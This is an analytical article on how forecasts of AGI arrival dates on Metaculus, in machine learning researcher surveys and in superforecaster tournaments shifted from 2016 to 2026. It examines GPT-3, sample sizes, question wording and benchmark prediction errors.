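In 2020 and 2021 Metaculus calculated a second figure, which it says gave more weight to people with good records and was made more extreme to correct for common biases. On questions settled in 2021, this figure was hardly more accurate than the Community Prediction. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, was 0.107, against 0.108.

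Forecasts on narrow, near-term questions can show a surprise clearly. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Scott Alexander's blog, reports that before DeepMind's AlphaGo played Fan Hui, forecasters gave a Go program a 30% chance of beating a professional, and that they gave 90% after AlphaGo won. One event explains that jump, whereas the AGI median moved over months in which many things happened, and nobody could check it against an outcome.

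### What the forecasters were dating

The question on weakly general AI opened on 18 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Its four tests cover conversation, pronouns, SAT mathematics read from images and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to the full text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a typical college-educated person could easily do all four. The date that counts is when the system is first publicly described, not when its developers finish it. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

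The text also referred forecasters to two surveys of experts. In one, half the researchers gave HLMI at least an even chance by 2040. In the other, the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 2040 to well past 2100. Both surveys were about machines that could do most or all human work, which is much harder than passing the question's four tests. Early participants who relied on the surveys would therefore have given dates that were too late.

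GPT-3 made progress on only part of what the question required. It scored 77.7% on Winogrande, listed in the question as a suitable pronoun test, but the pass mark was 90%. It couldn't read an image of an exam page or play a video game. Anyone who moved their forecast much earlier because of GPT-3 was assuming that similar methods would soon work on images and games too.

### The median from 2020 to 2022

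Alexander recorded the clearest figures from these two years in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*. On 8 February 2021 the median on Metaculus was 2036, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2029 to 2059. Forecasters gave about a 10% chance that the system would arrive within a few years and another 10% that it would take more than a century.

Most of the other readings are second-hand. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 article in The Decoder, covers early 2020, when about 20 people had answered. The figures for 2020 and late 2021 come from comments on an online forum in spring 2022.

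| Date | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | The Decoder, about three years later |
| August 2020 | 2032 | Forum comment, spring 2022 |
| November 2020 | 2032 | Another forum comment, spring 2022 |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, at the time |
| October 2021 | 2047 | Forum comment, spring 2022 |
| Early spring 2022 | 2042 | The Decoder, a year later |
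| Later in spring 2022 | 2036 | Forum post, at the time |

Some of these figures support each other. Two commenters gave 2032 for different months of 2020. The forum post described 2036 as six years earlier than the previous estimate, which matches the 2042 reported by The Decoder. The starting point of 2050 comes from one press report, and the peak of 2047 from one comment, so the exact size of both movements is uncertain.

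The forecast reached its low of 2032 in the same month as the LessWrong thread whose combined median was 2047. Most participants in that thread were forecasting something harder than passing four tests, so the two groups may have disagreed by less than fifteen years.

### The fall of 2020

The drop in the median fits the timing of GPT-3, whose paper came out at the end of May and whose demonstrations spread in July. But the starting median of 2050 is unreliable because it came from only 20 people. By early spring 2022, 284 people had answered the question and the original 20 made up at most 7% of them, so comparing 2050 with any later median mostly means comparing different people's forecasts.

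The median of 20 answers is also noisy. If 20 people had drawn their answers at random from the February 2021 distribution, their median would have fallen between about 2030 and 2056 95% of the time. This range overstates the noise, because part of the distribution's width comes from each person's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between people. Still, chance and new forecasters could together account for a good part of the 18 years, and nobody can say how much GPT-3 contributed without the individual forecasts.

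### The rise of 2021

One forum commenter wondered whether the median date moved later because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4. This is plausible, since anyone who, like Andy Jones, had expected far larger models within months had reason to move their date later when none came.

The median moved eleven years later, and the passing of time explains very little of that change. If forecasters in February 2021 had put 3% of their probability on the next eight months, ruling out those months would have moved the median later by only about a year.

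However, a modest change of opinion would have been enough to produce the rest of the shift. In February a quarter of the probability lay between 2036 and 2059, or about 1.1 percentage points a year if it was evenly spread. To move the median to 2047, forecasters only had to lower their probability of AGI by that year from about 62% to 50%. They would have become somewhat more doubtful, but the change in the median date would look like a complete change of mind.

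A July 2021 analysis, mentioned in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users had expected AI to progress faster than it did. It covered 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The typical forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. Most of the questions looked less than a year ahead, so the results were of little help in judging forecast dates in the 2030s.

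Random noise is a weaker explanation for the rise than for the fall, because more people were forecasting by then. Forecasts on a separate Metaculus question, about a more demanding kind of AI, also drifted later through 2021. Many of the same people probably answered both questions, so the second is not independent confirmation, but it makes it less likely that the rise was an accident of one question.

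### What newcomers could do in a month

In spring 2022 the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month, and the median date moved from 2042 to 2036. Google had just presented PaLM, and alarmed discussion of several new papers was drawing attention to the question. One forum commenter said that either the existing forecasters had moved their dates earlier or people with earlier dates had joined.

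The number of newcomers limits how far they alone could have moved the median. Suppose none of the original 284 changed their answers and all 70 newcomers gave earlier dates than the old median. The new median would be the 177th of 354 answers. Seventy of the answers below it would be from newcomers, so it would match the 107th answer of the original group, at about the 38th percentile. Given the spread of answers in February 2021, this would move the median three or four years earlier.

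The newcomers' forecasts were also more recent, so they carried more weight. If each counted twice as much as an old one, the new median would be at about the 25th percentile of the original group, about seven years earlier. The actual drop was six years. New arrivals could have caused all of it, but only if nearly all of them gave early dates. Some surely did not, so some existing forecasters had probably changed their minds too.

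Newcomers would have had less effect if they had copied the displayed median. A commenter on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* looked for this habit among Metaculus users and found little sign of it overall, although users somewhat favored the displayed median and very strongly favored multiples of five.

### The harder question

In August 2020 Metaculus opened its question on general AI, which requires a much more capable system. The judges in its Turing test try to expose the machine with difficult questions. According to the text reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, the system must also be able to assemble a model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions. The Decoder gives medians for both questions in 2022 and 2023, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives them for 31 October 2022. The figures for November 2025 come from the page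 for Anthony's question, those for April 2026 from the Longterm Wiki's copy of Metaculus's question list, and those for July 2026 from a later version of that list.

| Date | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 |
| April 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 |
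| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

Most of the drop happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In about half a year, the first median fell by 14 years and the second by 17. Both changes are about as large as the drop in 2020, but by then hundreds of people had answered, and the medians never returned to their former level. If Metaculus recorded a lasting change of opinion, it was this one rather than the one after GPT-3.

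The 2023 LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plots the general-AI forecasts over time. A straight line through all of them shows the predicted date moving 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. If that trend had continued, forecasters would have been predicting on 9 October 2025 that AGI had just arrived. Using only the forecasts from 2022 onwards gives 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed, and the question is still open. A median can move quickly for a year and then stop, so its past movement alone is no reason to extrapolate.

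Commenters on the plot noticed that the dates had drifted later throughout 2021 and then dropped sharply. One said that research had kept confirming the scaling hypothesis that year, and could not think of any important event around December 2021, when the line seemed to turn. Another thought the data were too noisy to identify the month, and suggested that people had begun to notice how much better models reasoned when they wrote out intermediate steps.

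The site's AGI forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In November 2025, the median forecasts for weakly general and general AI were about 67 months apart. Yet on a third question, forecasters expected only 36 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, even though a superintelligence should be able to pass the general-AI tests. Part of the discrepancy is mathematical, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. The groups answering the questions probably also held different views, since the third question had 332 forecasters and the general-AI question had about 1,800.

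In July 2025, the forecast date for weakly general AI on Anthony's question page was 2 May 2027. Over roughly the next year it moved almost sixteen months later, so the expected wait grew even though leading models improved greatly. Forecasters may doubt that anyone will bother to demonstrate a single system on these four tests. If so, the date has become a poor measure of how close they think AGI is.

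### Human-machine parity by 2040

A third long-running question avoids some of these problems. Anthony (2016) asked for a probability rather than a date in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* To test for parity, expert interviewers exchange text messages with an AI and a human scientist, both with internet access. If the interviewers can't tell which is which, the machine has reached parity.

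The question opened on 1 December 2016, so forecasters had been answering it for three and a half years when GPT-3 appeared. Its deadline is fixed, and by 2020 the group had grown well beyond the first few forecasters, so the change in its probability between April and September 2020 would be the best public evidence of how GPT-3 changed opinion on Metaculus. However, the available figures are from years later. The median on the question by Anthony was 97.5% in October 2024 and 96% in November 2025. Forecasters had become nearly certain, but these figures do not show when.

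The mean in October 2024 was 83.2%, far below the median, which does not reflect a minority of much lower answers. If most people had answered 97.5% and the rest 20%, that minority would have been a little under a fifth of the total.

By February 2021 Metaculus also had a question on whether the odds on parity would ever triple within a month, as they would if the probability rose from 60% to 81.8%. Alexander liked the question as a way to find out whether forecasters expected gradual progress or a sudden shock. It also defines a shock without relying on anyone's memory of how surprised people were.

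### Steinhardt's contest

Questions about test scores over a year or two can show whether forecasters were expecting too much or too little. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Participants predicted the best published score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025:

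- MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had released;
- MMLU, multiple-choice exams in subjects from high-school to postgraduate level;
- Something Something v2, a test of recognising what happens in short videos;
- a version of the image test CIFAR-10 in which someone alters the pictures to mislead the program.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first predictions with the results:

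| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when they made their predictions. They expected it to reach 52% in 2025, and it nearly did so three years early.

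These forecasters were not sceptics by the standards of the time. Steinhardt found their forecast for 2025 startlingly high. He expected the MATH test to stay hard for years, and believed the typical machine learning researcher would have predicted even less progress than he did. When his group released the test, at least one person told them it was pointless because models were so far from solving it. The group had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that better algorithms would be needed if that continued.

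The contest's prizes were small, at $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, or an average of about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind's software also sometimes prevented people from entering a wide enough range. Neither problem seems to explain the error on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, thought he would probably have given more weight to high scores if the software had let him combine several curves, but he was still 90% sure that the actual score would have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

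The size of the miss did depend on luck. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. Had it come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Their 2023 forecast of 21% would then have proved far too low. They were wrong about the speed of progress either way, but a single annual check can easily exaggerate or hide such an error.

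Minerva also only partly supports the scaling hypothesis. Google trained it further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and its results used written-out reasoning and a vote among several answers, methods that came into use after the earlier results on MATH. A forecaster who extrapolated from model size alone, without allowing for better ways of using the models, would have predicted slow progress.

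In the second year, Metaculus did much better than Hypermind. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared predictions for June 2023 made the previous summer. The MATH score rose to 69.6%, close to the middle of his forecast, and he judged Metaculus slightly better than himself. Hypermind missed badly again on MMLU. Two benchmarks are a small sample, and everyone made these predictions after Minerva. The results therefore show that forecasters adjusted quickly to a surprise, but don't show that Metaculus users would have foreseen it in 2021.

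### Scores, chips and papers

Metaculus ran its own contest during the same period. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, and *2020 forecasting in review* gives the prize fund as $50,000. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto checked the forecasts on those questions for bias. Forecasters were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

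The forecasts did only a little better than an even spread of probability over the possible answers, and much worse than Metaculus's average on other questions of this type. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. Most questions had between 25 and 100, so this result can't be used to defend the AGI median of early 2020, which came from about 20 people.

The errors about computing power are less relevant to AI than they might appear, because some of the questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. These mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips used for training networks. The underestimate of benchmark progress matters more for forecasts of AGI, and it agrees with Steinhardt's result. His participants made their predictions in August and September 2021, just before the Metaculus median reached 2047, so they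 were expecting slow progress in mathematics while Metaculus forecasters were moving their AGI dates later. Prieto's results don't establish that 2047 was too late, because models could improve rapidly on well-defined tests but take much longer to have effects outside them.

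## 2016 to 2022: the researchers and forecasters who did not move

The Metaculus median moved by more than a decade twice within two years, but the date that machine learning researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed near 2060 from 2016 to 2022. Experienced forecasters who spent four months on a similar question in 2022 also arrived at 2060, though for a less demanding kind of system. These results suggest that GPT-3 changed few minds outside a small group, but the evidence is limited because hardly anyone is known to have answered the same question both before and after GPT-3.

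### Three surveys

Grace and colleagues ran the first of three similar surveys in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported the second, from 2019, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 questions almost unchanged. All three teams invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences.

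| Survey | Researchers invited | Replies | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2,652 | 524 (20%), of which 296 were used | Machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | 2059 |

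Differences of a year or two between these dates are not meaningful, because the method of analysis can produce them. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The analysts fitted a curve to each respondent's points and then combined the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* When Zhang and colleagues applied their own method to the 2016 answers, they got 2058 instead of 2061. AI Impacts later improved its data cleaning, which changed its 2022 result from 2059 to 2060.

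The 2019 survey can't show any effect of GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues collected most of the answers in September and October 2019 and the rest in March 2020, two months before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. They also asked about an easier event than the other surveys did, so respondents with the same views as those surveyed in 2016 should have given an earlier date.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys are therefore the only pair with the same wording from before and after GPT-3. Nearly four of the six years between them had passed before GPT-3 appeared. If researchers shifted their forecasts to later dates during those years and to earlier dates afterwards, the changes could have cancelled out.

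### The same date, a shorter wait

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait for HLMI had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the predicted date had moved by only two years, or by one after the recalculation.

In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that HLMI would arrive within nine years. By 2022 six of those years had passed without it, which should have moved the median date about two or three years later. The median instead moved slightly earlier, so researchers' confidence in AI had grown a little more than the dates suggest. The date for a 10% chance did move later, from 2025 to 2029.

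### Forty-nine people who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues also asked all 352 of the 2016 respondents the original HLMI question again. They received 84 replies and could match 49 to the person's earlier answers. The combined forecast of these 49 had moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, so the expected wait had grown by about eleven years. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant.

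This is the best evidence of whether individual researchers changed their minds, because new participants could not have caused the shift. It suggests that opinion was, if anything, moving away from early dates just before GPT-3. It doesn't cover what the same people thought after GPT-3. AI Impacts invited earlier participants back in 2022 and asked them the same questions, but its summary of the survey includes no results for this group.

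The researchers newly contacted in 2019 did not expect HLMI any sooner than those surveyed in 2016, but they were not generally pessimistic about AI. They predicted that a program would write a *New York Times* bestseller in 2034, whereas the 2016 answers, analysed the same way, gave 2059. This shift came before GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues thought that recent progress with Transformers might explain it.

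### How the wording moves the answer

In 2022, as in 2016, respondents asked for a year gave earlier dates for HLMI than those asked for a probability, although someone with a settled opinion would give the same forecast either way. Those asked for a year expected HLMI in 29 years, while the probabilities given by the others implied 46 years. This 17-year gap is far larger than any change in the overall date between 2016 and 2022.

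Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave the two equal weight. The gap between the versions makes the combined date unreliable, but it matters less when comparing surveys that combine them in the same way. Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, says in the organization's *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is.

Asking about the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation instead of every task, has an even larger effect. The gap from 2016 persisted in the later surveys:

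| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 (recalculated) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later. Judged by that question alone, researchers became more sceptical in the years around GPT-3. Fewer people answered it, and a few extreme answers can easily shift such distant dates, but the result is still a reason not to treat the stable HLMI date as a precise measure of opinion.

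The results for particular jobs are just as hard to reconcile. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task better than people in 30 years, but expected the automation of AI research to take 109 years. AI research is a set of tasks, so machines could not do every task better than people 79 years before they could do AI research.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why answers to the HLMI and automation questions differed. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The automation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and thinking about real jobs may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have taken "occupations" to include more physical work, or have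 dated the year when employers would actually replace people, although the question was only about feasibility.

### Forecasts that could be checked

The surveys also included 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a school essay. Alexander's article *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, compared the predictions with what had happened by 2023. The 2016 group did well, predicting six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% interval. They had been nearly certain that a program would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and none had.

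The 2022 group did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by the time he wrote, and eight of the nine fell outside the group's 90% intervals. All nine also came sooner than the group expected, but that is weaker evidence of poor forecasting. The earliest median forecast on his list was for 2024, so anything he could mark as achieved in 2023 had to be early.

Some of the milestones had happened before the survey began. A poker program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that milestone in 2027. Being asked to predict something that had already happened may have confused them, so Alexander also looked at five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The forecasts had put these four to ten years away.

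He suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a hard but not hopeless problem, and give about the same number whenever someone asks. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone date in fact moved three years later, half as far as it would have if people had given the same number of years both times.

For some tasks involving language and mathematics, however, the researchers of 2022 gave much earlier dates than those of 2016, even though their date for HLMI was nearly the same. The forecast for proving publishable mathematical theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to 2027, and for writing a bestselling novel from 2046 to 2032.

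### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions about politics and economics that were settled within a year or so. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months they made forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. The tournament finished at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

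One question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the forecasts were:

| Group | Forecasters | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
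| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

The superforecasters were more sceptical than the machine learning researchers, because they gave the same date for something much easier than HLMI. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040, and the tournament's organisers considered general AI harder to achieve than the system in their own question. The experts' date of 2046 is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought, because most of the experts who answered worked in other fields, including nuclear and biological risk.

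The tournament shows that superforecasters gave late dates two years after GPT-3. It had no earlier round, so it can't show that they had kept those dates through GPT-3's release. Their answers also weren't independent. The spread of their medians on this question shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' medians grew by 35%.

The teams' written reasons show that they knew the case for early dates. Some cited recent progress and the possibility that scaling laws would continue to hold. Others thought that the laws would fail without new breakthroughs, that training data would run short, that the last steps would be the hardest, or that a war or recession would slow research. Some discounted Metaculus forecasts as biased towards early dates.

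A follow-up survey found that these opinions were not firmly held either. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much. Only 26% thought this at least 50% likely, yet 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arrive within 50 years. Their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3% by 2100 but 3.8% by 2070. No one person could consistently hold both estimates, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

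Part of their forecast can already be checked. The organisers put the superforecasters' predictions about trends such as spending and hardware into Ajeya Cotra's model but kept her estimates of how much compute was needed. The resulting median was about 2080, three decades later than hers, so the superforecasters must have expected slower growth overall than she did. Effective compute grew much faster than even Cotra had assumed.

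### Why the date stayed near 2060

Many specialists may have found GPT-3 unremarkable. Its design was familiar, and prominent researchers argued publicly that it was no step towards general intelligence. Yet respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey agreed with much of what advocates of scaling believed about the past. AI Impacts asked them how much less progress there would have been if the price of computing had fallen to a fifth instead of a twentieth. The median answer was 60% less, compared with 50% less if algorithms had progressed half as much and 25% less if researchers had put in half as much effort. Most respondents thus thought falling hardware prices had been very important, but they didn't conclude that HLMI was near.

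A researcher could have been impressed by GPT-3's writing and still have had good reason to leave the date for HLMI alone. HLMI means every task, so its date depends on the tasks that take longest, and GPT-3 couldn't do physical tasks such as folding laundry. In the 2022 survey, the forecast for folding laundry had moved later by more than five years, and the one for a robot winning a five-kilometre race against people had moved later by six.

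The milestones they missed are harder to explain this way. A respondent who expects a 2019 achievement to happen in 2027 has probably not heard about it. Many respondents work on specialised problems, such as computer vision or robot arms, and don't need to follow research on poker or language models.

Alexander thinks many researchers had no settled view of when HLMI would arrive, and the effects of question wording support him. He compares them to Americans in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". But when Grace and colleagues asked the 2016 respondents how much they had thought about the timing of HLMI, 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal", 28% a moderate amount, and only 33% little or very little. Those who had thought about it often may still not have worked out a consistent answer.

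Changes in who answered could also have hidden a shift. Only about 45 of the 2022 respondents had taken part before, and the number of authors at the two conferences had grown enormously. The survey may also have missed the people most affected by GPT-3. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical than staff of the leading AI companies about explosive growth driven by AI. If the same was true in 2022, a survey dominated by universities would have recorded little of the change inside OpenAI or DeepMind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to answer, which could bias the results in the other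 direction.

The remaining explanation is that researchers correctly judged the evidence too weak to justify an earlier date. The 2022 survey took place after many Metaculus users had concluded from Google's PaLM that scaling still worked, so anyone following the subject had more evidence than GPT-3 alone. Still, none of these systems was reliable enough for ordinary work. The researchers' actions over the following year count somewhat against this explanation.

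### When the researchers did move

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. With 2,778 researchers taking part, the forecast date for HLMI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the recalculated 2022 result. Between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3, the date had moved by one year.

The organisers had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but found no sign that this affected opinion much. The wording of the question can't explain the change either. Asking for probabilities produces later dates, yet respondents asked that way still expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the combined estimate of 37 years from both versions of the question in 2022.

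Like GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not do physical tasks such as folding laundry. If those tasks had been the main reason for a date near 2060, the two new systems should not have moved it by thirteen years. Some respondents may have concluded that AI would soon speed up robotics research. Others may have used a capable chatbot for the first time and reconsidered an estimate they had never examined closely. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment Alexander quotes, observed that forecasts often change around striking events because the events make people think the question through again.

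The forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Because a year had also passed between the surveys, the typical wait had shortened by two years. Proportionally, the changes were closer. Two years is a quarter of the wait for a task eight years away, while the wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24.

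AI Impacts gathered the answers for its next survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the date for HLMI had moved another five years earlier, to 2042. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received replies from 10%, half the 2019 rate. They think the survey probably under-represents the leading AI companies, whose staff publish less and less at the conferences it draws names from.

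Superforecasters no longer always give later dates than experts on questions about AI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when a system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028.
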